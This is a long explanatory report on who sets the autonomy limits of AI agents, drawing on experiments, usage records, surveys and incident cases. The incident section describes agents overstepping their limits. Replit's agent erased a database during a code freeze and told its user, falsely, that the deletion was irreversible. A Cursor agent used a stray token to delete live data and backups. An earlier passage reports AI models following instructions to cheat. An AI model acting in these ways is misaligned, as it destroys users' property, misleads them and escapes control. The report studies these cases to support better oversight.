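For example, suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35, and the F1 score is about 0.47, close to the tool group's average of 0.48. These experienced managers missed more than half the errors even when they thought of the draft as their own work.

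Across all 813 managers, Wiles and colleagues found that the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. The label mattered only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. The table shows how far the "AI employee" group differed from the tool group, in percentage points (hundredths for the F1 score), with the tool group's average in brackets.

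| Outcome | All managers | Companies without agents on charts | Companies with agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

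Wiles and colleagues interpret the last column as a loss of ownership. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone supervising an employee can think the employee made it. A company can retrain or dismiss an employee but cannot discipline software, so nobody faces the consequences for whatever responsibility managers assign to the AI system. The managers also keep formal authority as final approvers, but real authority may pass to whatever produced the draft.

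The increase in requests for further review is harder to interpret. Nearly everyone asked for a second review when asking had no consequences, so the researchers added rewards and penalties. Managers gained three tickets if they asked for a second review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. In companies with agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly, that is, to ask after a poor review or decline after a good one. They checked less well, but many also sent the work to someone else when it needed another look. Whether this would help a real company depends on how carefully the next person checks, which the experiment did not measure.

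### How much weight the subgroup can carry

Wiles and colleagues do not state how many of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on their charts. If the share was the same as in the survey, about 187 did, or roughly 60 in each of the three groups. The accuracy figures cover even fewer managers, because 100 of the 813 had no accuracy score.

Small groups produce imprecise estimates. The paper's figures show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the more common 95% intervals and so more likely to exclude zero. In the finding on responsibility, the label's effect on managers' own share was 9.8 points more negative in companies with agents on their org charts than in other companies (standard error 5.2 points). The 90% interval for this difference runs from about −18 to −1, but the 95% interval runs from about −20 to just above zero.

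The other two findings are firmer, because their 95% intervals exclude zero. Requests for further review differed by 25 points between the two kinds of company (interval about 8 to 42), and accuracy differed by 8.4 points (about 1 to 16). The true effect on accuracy could still be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

Wiles and colleagues also could not assign managers to companies at random. Companies with agents on their charts are more often very large, and their managers in the sample were more junior and keener on AI. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the pattern. None did, but some other difference between the companies still could explain it.

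It is also unclear how firmly the researchers had planned this comparison. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* before it began in January 2026. The public entry lists the three descriptions and the main outcomes but does not mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Ragnar Heil, who works with Microsoft's Copilot, discusses a later version of the paper in a blog post of the same title, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Heil writes that the split by organization chart was not the main one the researchers had registered. When researchers can divide a sample in several ways, one division may show a large effect by chance, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more managers from these companies.

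Much of the press coverage left this out. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", but didn't mention that the average effect was close to zero. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) also described the effects as if they applied to everyone. Rogelberg added that the "AI employee" group worried more about losing their jobs, but the March 2026 paper found no detectable effect of the label on this worry. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, did report that differences among the full groups were insignificant.

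Accounts also differ on how much accuracy fell. The March paper reports 16%, as does HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* for the version published in July. Heil reports 17%, with the other main results unchanged. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. In the March paper, the F1 score fell by 16%, but recall alone fell by about 0.07 from 0.37, or 19%.

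### When people hold the human more responsible

A manager may not always shift responsibility to an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person.

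On a 100-point scale, participants assigned a person 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the person's teammate was an AI system rather than a human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that person and could have blamed the machine. In the first experiment, people gave themselves 48 points alongside an AI system and 41 alongside a human colleague. The difference was largest when they judged someone else's responsibility for a serious lending failure, at 66 points against 51. An ordinary filing error produced a difference of 11 points, so the effect did not depend on serious harm.

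Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In their account, people see an AI system as working within limits set by someone else, so they hold responsible the human who could have questioned it. If this is right, the effect could weaken as companies raise their agents' autonomy thresholds, because the agents would seem less like tools. The experiments did not vary the AI's permissions, so they do not test this. They were also not preregistered, and they asked people to judge an imagined mistake rather than check real work.

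The two sets of findings are partly compatible because they use different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare an AI "employee" with an AI tool, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI teammate with a human one. When Wiles and colleagues make a similar comparison, the difference is small, with managers assigning themselves 59% of the responsibility for drafts from an AI tool and 56% for drafts from a human employee. A manager who signs off on work may feel responsible for it whoever drafted it, while someone in a team of equals has more room to share the blame.

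For a company, feeling responsible after a failure is different in practice from checking carefully beforehand. A support worker who accepts the blame for a bad refund may still have approved it without reviewing it.

### Delegating to avoid blame

Economists have studied the same behavior between people, using small sums of money. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants repeatedly divide money with a passive recipient. Some divided it themselves, and others hired another participant to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Nobody had to order an agent to be selfish, because the people hiring could choose agents who gave little away.

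A retailer could do something similar when it chooses a refund agent. If the sponsor compares vendors by how much they reduce refund costs, the retailer may pick the agent that wrongly refuses the most claims, without deciding that customers should lose valid refunds.

Delegation can also protect the person who delegates. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One person could choose an equal split of 5 each, or an unequal split that gave 9 each to the first person and a second person and 1 each to the other two. The first person could also hand the decision to the second. In some sessions, the people at risk of getting 1 could then pay to reduce the others' earnings.

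Punishment fell mainly on whoever chose the unequal split, even when that was the second person and the first had made the outcome possible by delegating. People also delegated much more often when they could be punished. So the wish to avoid blame can be a reason to hand over a decision, separate from any gain in speed or skill.

If a company investigating a failure asks only who approved the last step, a sponsor who set a generous threshold can escape responsibility, as the first person in the experiment did. The blame may fall instead on a support worker who had seconds to look at the case, or on the agent. To hold the sponsor responsible, the company needs a record of who chose the threshold.

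AI systems can also make it easier to delegate dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies in which people could earn more by misreporting. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and were paid according to the number reported. When they reported it themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it.

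Some participants wrote a rule stating which number the machine should report for each roll, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others only set a general goal on a scale between accuracy and profit, which let them ask for more profit without telling the machine to lie. Between 12% and 16% of them stayed honest.

Later studies in the series compared AI models with people hired to do the reporting. The people usually refused instructions to cheat fully, while the AI models usually complied. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The finding about instructions concerns human behavior, so it is less likely to go out of date.

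The experiment also gives a company a reason to prefer explicit limits. An instruction like "keep refund costs down" lets a sponsor benefit from wrongful refusals without asking for them. With a rule that specifies which claims the agent may refuse, and above what amount a person must review them, someone has to write down that choice. The experiment tested honesty about die rolls, so this is an extrapolation, but the reasoning applies to any decision-maker, including a risk team that wants fewer payouts.

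### Taking risks with other people's money

A sponsor who sets a high threshold is usually taking a risk on other people's behalf, without meaning to deceive anyone. Experiments on such decisions typically ask people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for someone else.

On average, people take slightly more risk when deciding for others than for themselves. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk*, combined 128 effects from 71 papers and found a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some of the studies found no difference or more caution when people decided for others.

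In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with participants drawn from the Danish population. Participants made the same choices for others as for themselves when the gambles could only produce gains, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. The researchers attribute this difference to people being less averse to losses that fall on someone else. Setting a refund limit is a choice of this kind, because it can lead to losses for other people.

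Charness and Jackson (2009), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, found more caution instead. Their participants played a game in which cooperating paid best but was risky because it failed unless the other side cooperated too. In some rounds, their decisions also determined a silent partner's earnings. Many people played the same way in both versions, but most of those who changed chose the safer option when a partner depended on them. Feeling responsible for someone can therefore reduce risk-taking, at least when that person is easy to picture.

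Most of these experiments leave out the sponsor's reward for the upside, which matters in a company. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) added it by giving decision-makers incentives similar to bonus contracts, which paid them more for taking risks with other people's earnings. The decision-makers responded to the incentives without much apparent concern for those who bore the risk, although their personalities made some difference.

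These results suggest that the sponsor's share of the benefits is a bigger problem than any general carelessness with other people's money. That agrees with the refund example, in which the sponsor was not unusually willing to take risks. So replacing an enthusiastic sponsor with a more conscientious one may achieve little if the bonus stays the same.

### When accountability improves judgment

The usual remedy is to make someone accountable. Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for what it does. Research on accountability suggests that this can help, depending on how it is done.

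Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. People need to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know the audience's own views. The audience should care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in a particular outcome.

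When these conditions are missing, people who must answer to an audience whose views they know tend to move toward those views, which takes less effort than thinking the question through. People who learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a position tend to defend it. A sponsor who must justify a refund limit to a chief executive known to want rapid adoption is likely to argue for a high limit. The same sponsor may propose a low one to a compliance officer known to dislike agents, and in both cases the limit might not reflect what the agent can do.

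For the same reason, a review is more likely to improve the threshold if it happens before the sponsor has chosen a number. If the company asks for a justification once the agent is running and the sponsor has announced the savings, it will probably get a defense of the existing threshold.

A chargeback depends on outcomes, so it is in some tension with the preference for judging how people decide. The economic case for a chargeback does not require anyone to think more carefully. But a manager who has already paid for several failures may keep the agent in the hope of recovering the loss. A company could use both approaches by billing the sponsor for failures and separately asking it to explain how it tested the agent, what it counted as a loss and which cases it left out. A reviewer could judge those answers before any failure occurred.

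The ALEX-3 experiment suggests that formal accountability may not be enough. Every manager was responsible for signing off on the documents, yet even those in the tool group missed most of the errors, probably in part because they had only twenty minutes to check five documents. A named owner who lacks the time or information to check an agent's work will have difficulty doing better, however responsible that person feels.

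### Who sets the limit

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned who sets an AI agent's autonomy threshold. The experiments described here vary who seems responsible, who receives the money or what people call the AI. In all of them, the researchers decided who would hold the decision or the option to delegate it. The results show that people can become less careful when they are able to pass responsibility on, but not whether a sponsor, a risk team or a group of risk-bearers would choose the best threshold.

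Some experiments come closer to this question by varying the agent's autonomy limit. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes messages for its user at three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user must approve or edit every message. At the middle level, the agent sends messages but stops for approval when it detects information that might be sensitive. At the highest level, the agent sends everything and the user can only watch. The middle level is a full autonomy threshold, but the researchers set it for the participants.

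Wiles and colleagues asked the participating managers how much authority an assistant like the one in the experiment should have. In the tool group, 43% favored letting it make at least some decisions without human intervention. Labeling it an "AI employee" raised this share by about 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while describing it as a human employee raised it by 23 points. So calling an AI system an employee did little to persuade managers to give it the freedom they would give a person. The managers were all reviewing the assistant's work, and none had bought the system or stood to gain from it, so their answers don't show how a sponsor would have chosen.

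A company with many similar teams could run the missing experiment. The retailer, for example, could randomly assign its regional support centers to different ways of setting the refund limit. In some, the head of customer operations would set it. In others, finance and support would set it, or the sponsor would propose a limit subject to their approval. The retailer would then compare savings, wrongful payments, wrongful refusals and repair hours, auditing a sample of refused claims to count the wrongful refusals. It could learn a good deal about refund limits from a year of such data, but much less about agents that can cause rare and very large losses, because most centers would never have such a loss.

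## Who sets the limits today: usage records, interviews and surveys

Usage records, interviews and surveys show who sets autonomy thresholds now, but researchers have not yet tested who would choose the best ones. Most of the records come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that customers' own agents took.

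A developer who uses a coding agent often decides how much autonomy it has. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that in other kinds of work, the person working with an AI system may not be the one who set its autonomy. The records therefore show more about users than about managers such as the retailer's head of customer operations.

### What users choose

Anthropic collected its data in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

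Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently and have not necessarily given up oversight. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting.

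The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

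In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. About 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they do when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Some of the other 66% may never have seen an agent try to run such a command.

Better models are probably not the only reason people give agents more freedom. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was steady, and that it would have jumped when new models came out if capability alone were responsible. Turns may have grown longer partly because regular users came to trust the agent.

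The agent also limits itself. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the vendor's training helps determine when the agent consults a person.

How much autonomy an agent gets depends more on who is using it than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, differences between kinds of work explained only 2%, and neither explained the remaining 70%. If companies were matching thresholds to risk, the kind of work should probably matter more. But each developer's answers reflect the employer's rules, so some of the 28% may come from differences between companies.

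Responsibility seems to make people more cautious. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. The survey covered what developers would accept rather than what they had allowed, but it is some of the most direct evidence that people who are responsible for a result would set a lower limit.

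### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some kinds of request.

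Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who click fastest may reach 50 requests first.

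Deadlines make the problem worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In the survey, about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably too low, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

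Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is not good evidence of what people want. This matters to any company that uses past approvals to justify a higher threshold. If the retailer's support workers had approved 97% of refunds above $500, the sponsor could argue that the agent should issue those refunds without asking. But the record would look much the same if the workers had stopped reading the claims.

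Even a careful reader sometimes cannot judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, a person who agrees to run an ordinary-looking setup script also agrees to whatever code is inside it. All 290 reports describe failures, so they cannot show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

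In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the respondents aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

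Because of approval fatigue, a lower refund limit may not always reduce losses, although it does in the economic example. That example assumes that people catch the agent's mistakes above the limit. If the retailer cut the limit from $500 to $50, support workers might receive so many requests that they approved bad refunds along with good ones. The company would then pay for the extra reviews without avoiding the losses.

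### Vendors and employers

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting August 14, 2026. Users who never opened the settings went from approving each action to leaving most approvals to a second model. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on these plans. It kept auto mode optional for larger corporate customers at first and promised to notify their administrators before changing that.

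In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both results are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and the second is weaker evidence because auto mode users may have different habits and tasks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with artificial examples, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

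The change gives the vendor a larger part in setting the threshold. Anthropic decides what the second model treats as dangerous by default and how many blocked actions return the software to manual approval (three in a row or twenty in a session). Auto mode also suspends any user-written permission rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode is therefore stricter than the settings many users had chosen, though more permissive than the old default.

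Cursor, another coding tool, has made a similar system the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Cursor employees Gomes and McPeak, reports that most actions never reach the reviewing model because a list of permitted commands or an isolated environment already covers them. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 7% figure counts chats and the 40% figure counts actions, but they suggest that Cursor's default stops agents much less often than those companies' earlier controls did.

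Cursor's account also shows how a vendor's opinion becomes a customer's threshold. The company reduced about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions to 6,122 example actions, each labeled with the expected decision. It added artificial cases, such as an agent reading passwords or changing live data, because these rarely appear in ordinary work. If the model allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, Cursor usually took this to mean that its policy was unclear. Customers who keep the default rely on Cursor's judgment of which risks are acceptable in software development, although their own losses may be quite different.

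Employers can override these defaults. Garner Health, a US health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted it because constant requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Gusto's account in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* comes from an engineer on its AI developer-tools team. That team wants the tools to be useful and may not be the one that deals with the consequences when they fail. These are promotional accounts, so they would not include a company that regretted the change.

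Usage records show what a sponsor stands to gain. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This figure leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra changes or repairing bad ones. The people who adopted auto mode may also have been more productive already.

### Whether to require approval for every action

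Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. In its view, this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, because experienced users already rely on monitoring and intervention. It would rather judge oversight by whether people can see what the agent is doing and stop it. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Anthropic found that 87% of actions by customers' own agents had some human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

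The evidence on approval fatigue supports much of this argument, though Anthropic sells more if agents can run for longer. The argument depends on conditions common in software development. Developers can test code before they release it, and only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may be much harder in law, medicine or finance. Monitoring does little to help with a payment that the company cannot recover, and an approval gate might still be worthwhile there if it produced few enough requests for people to read. Anthropic itself still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

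Monitoring also requires records that many teams do not keep. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, even though 63% required an approval or warning before risky ones.

Users could also write their own rules in advance, when they are not in a hurry. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent sometimes tried to do more than the user had requested. Before the day began, some participants set a standing rule for each type of consequence. For most types they chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already waiting. According to Salerno and colleagues, these rules blocked less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review, and people explicitly approved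 most of the overreaching actions. Users may therefore need help setting a useful threshold, even when they have time to think.

### How companies limit agents in software work

Companies can restrict an agent before any user receives a request. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about AI in software work, conducted in March and April 2026. The practitioners came from fields including telecoms, defence, car-making, banking, government and business software.

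Firms in safety-critical or closely regulated fields deliberately limited what agents could do. Several allowed AI only to complete code within components that people had designed. One interviewee worked on driver-assistance systems, which aim for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. In that work, AI had little authority over the design of the whole system, more over individual components, and a growing role in reorganizing small pieces of code.

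Outsiders set many of these firms' rules. The car software had to meet international safety standards, and export controls required the defence firm to keep its AI systems in its home country. The defence interviewee also said that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, and that this law, rather than the technology, was the binding limit. The bank had gone further on its own by requiring a person to be involved in every AI system. Its representative admitted that this held the bank back but considered it a deliberate choice to reduce risk.

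Business software companies had no regulator's rules to copy, so they made up their own as they went. They tended to give agents wide authority over writing code and documentation, and much less in the finished product. One practitioner did not trust AI "at all", yet his company used autonomous agents to modernize old systems and kept people in control of major design decisions.

Sometimes the technical team set the limits because nobody above it had. At one national government's digital service, about 94% of development staff used AI tools every day before the policies were finished. The team made its own rule that the model must never see citizens' raw personal data.

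Bosch and colleagues suggest that an agent's authority should match the organization's ability to check and contain it. A mismatch creates risk if the agent has too much authority, or needless delay if a limited agent has too many controls. An engineering consultant described a $5 million underwater vehicle whose engineers had extended its autonomy without repeating its tests. It went off course in a trial and triggered its emergency shutdown. Bosch and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, which 18 interviews cannot test, and it doesn't specify who should judge whether the match is good enough.

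Safety-critical firms look less strict in developers' own accounts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 people worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. Both accounts could be true, since a developer may review requests less closely if the company has already ruled out the most dangerous ones. But senior practitioners usually know the policy better than they know how their colleagues respond to each request. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy added more safeguards to compensate.

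### What executives and auditors report

Surveys of managers cover more kinds of work, although they record what people believe rather than what they do. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions, which IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics. The executives' organizations had average annual revenue of $14.4 billion. IBM sells AI systems and software for controlling them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

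Two-thirds of the executives said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. About 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, and more than two-thirds said business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. Eighty percent said the chief executive had directly ordered them to transform the business. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year.

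This suggests that business units sponsor AI agents while the IT department answers for their failures. But everyone in the survey was a technology executive. A head of sales might describe the same events as a slow IT department getting in the way.

The executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. About 17% of these, or roughly nine per organization, were severe and took more than four hours to contain. Data exposure or a security breach was the main business impact in 37% of cases. Companies that monitor their agents closely will find more incidents, so a high count may partly reflect good monitoring. Some of the survey's other numbers are hard to reconcile. IBM expects the average number of agents per company to grow by 38% by 2027, but gives regional growth rates of 60% to 87%.

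ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. Their work is closer to investigating failures than to buying agents. The poll covered AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Some respondents may not have known about arrangements their employers had made, but a shutdown procedure is not much help in an emergency if the security staff don't know about it.

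A board can be ultimately responsible for an AI agent's limits without choosing any of them, since they could be a vendor's default or a developer's guess.

### Built-in limits and approval committees

IBM argues that companies should specify in advance what an agent can access and when it must stop, and have software enforce those limits instead of relying on approval committees. Its survey respondents expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, and each agent may make hundreds or thousands of decisions a day, so no committee could review them all.

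Someone still has to choose them, and IBM divides the work among five groups. The last column applies its division to the refund agent.

| Group | What IBM assigns to it | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform teams | Shared controls, including identity, logging and rollback | Build the refund cap and keep the logs |
| Risk and compliance | Policy thresholds, required evidence, and triggers for review | Set the $500 limit and the error rate that prompts a review |
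| Architecture teams | Standard designs and control points | Decide where in the payment process the agent must stop |
| Business units | Results, exceptions and operation within the limits | Run the service and handle disputed claims |
| Incident response | Shutdown, containment and recovery procedures | Suspend the agent and trace wrongful refunds |

Under this arrangement, the people who set the threshold may get no credit for the agent's savings, which in the economic example leads to a limit that is too low. The business unit would be accountable for results under limits it did not choose. Technology executives in IBM's own survey complained about a similar problem. A consent rule would avoid part of this problem by giving the business unit a say in the limit.

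To support its argument, IBM reports that companies with controls built into their systems, which it calls orchestrated control, run 16 times as many agents as companies that rely on manual governance and have operating margins 18% higher. But IBM warns that such associations do not prove cause. A company with thousands of agents practically has to automate its controls, and a profitable company can more easily afford the engineering.

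The measure of governance is also too broad to settle the question. IBM scored companies on seven features, including clear ownership, access controls, risk assessment before deployment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions. A company could have all of these and still use a committee to approve important changes. The retailer's committee could meet once to set the refund limit, and the software could then apply it to every claim.

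### Where the surveys and the records differ

The executives' complaint that they cannot keep up fits the usage records fairly well. Many Claude Code users wrote their own permission rules and switched off checks, and then the vendor changed the default for users who had left their settings alone. An IT department could approve a tool in July and find it running under a different threshold in September, unless an administrator had locked the setting.

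The surveys and the records are harder to compare on how often people approve what AI systems do. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said people review some afterwards, and 20% did not know. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of its customers' agent actions. But ISACA counted people's answers about their organizations, while Anthropic counted individual actions, many of them in software development. Anthropic also treats its figure as an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none.

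Neither figure measures how well people check. A manager could truthfully report that a person approves every action, and the log would contain every approval, even if that person had stopped reading after the fiftieth request. Only a test with planted requests, like Anthropic's, would show whether the person was still reading.

Another gap is that the records show permissions but not losses. Anthropic can see that a user let an agent run unsupervised, but usually not whether another department spent the following week repairing a database. IBM's survey counts incidents, but it relies on technology executives, who may not know how much time support staff or customers lost. A company could combine both kinds of evidence for its own agents. The retailer, for example, could ask customer operations, finance and support who set the refund limit, look up who last changed it in the software, and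 compare both answers with the department that paid for the last bad batch of refunds.

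## What AI agent incidents show about who granted authority and who paid

When an agent does visible damage, the people involved often publicly explain what happened. Their accounts can show which permission led to the loss, which usage records and surveys rarely do. Four questions help to compare these accounts: who granted the agent its authority, whether anyone knew how far it went, who bore the loss, and who changed the limit afterwards.

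Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to try comparing who granted the agent authority with who was harmed. In the first, at the software company Replit, the agent deleted data that belonged to the man using it. In the last, at Anthropic, the harm fell on a police department that did not know the agent existed.

### Replit: a founder's own data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs applications from written requests. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a University of Alicante blog, Lemkin had spent nine days working with the agent on an app for business contacts. He told it to freeze the code, and came back to find it had erased the database. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206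 executives and 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had set a strict autonomy threshold. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported his claim that he had told Replit not to change any code without permission. But the threshold existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent could still run commands on the live database because of how Replit had built its product. Lemkin seems to have believed that his code freeze would hold.

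He also had good reason to be careful, since the data was his. He picked a sensible limit, but the software did not enforce it. A chargeback would not solve this problem, because a sponsor would not learn from it what the agent can actually do.

The loss was smaller than it first looked, because Replit recovered the data. The agent had told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, and he appears to have accepted this. The Stack, which was skeptical of his account, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. Lemkin lost some time and his trust in the company, as he wrote in posts that NDTV reproduced. Leo's Lightbulbs adds that he got a refund.

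Replit then changed the limit for its customers because one well-known customer, Lemkin, had complained in public. Two days after his complaint, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and said the company had started automatically separating the database that developers experiment on from the one in live use. This limit is enforced by the system, outside the model, and doesn't depend on a customer knowing what to forbid.

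### PocketOS: a token with more power than its task

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of the system). When the agent ran into a credential problem, it deleted the storage volume holding the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept with the volume.

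The agent got its authority from a token, a digital credential it found in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, according to a summary on bubbles.town, but it also let its holder delete live data. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an interview-based article for IBM, quotes Crane's complaint that Railway required no confirmation and did not confine the token to one environment.

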